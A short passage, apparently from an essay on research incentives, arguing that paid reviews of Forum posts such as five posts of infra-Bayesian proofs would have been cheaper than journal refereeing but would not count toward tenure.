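Paid reviews on the Forum would have been a cheaper way to improve checking. A few thousand dollars might have paid for a careful reading of the five posts of infra-Bayesian proofs, but the posts still wouldn't have counted as refereed publications in a tenure file.
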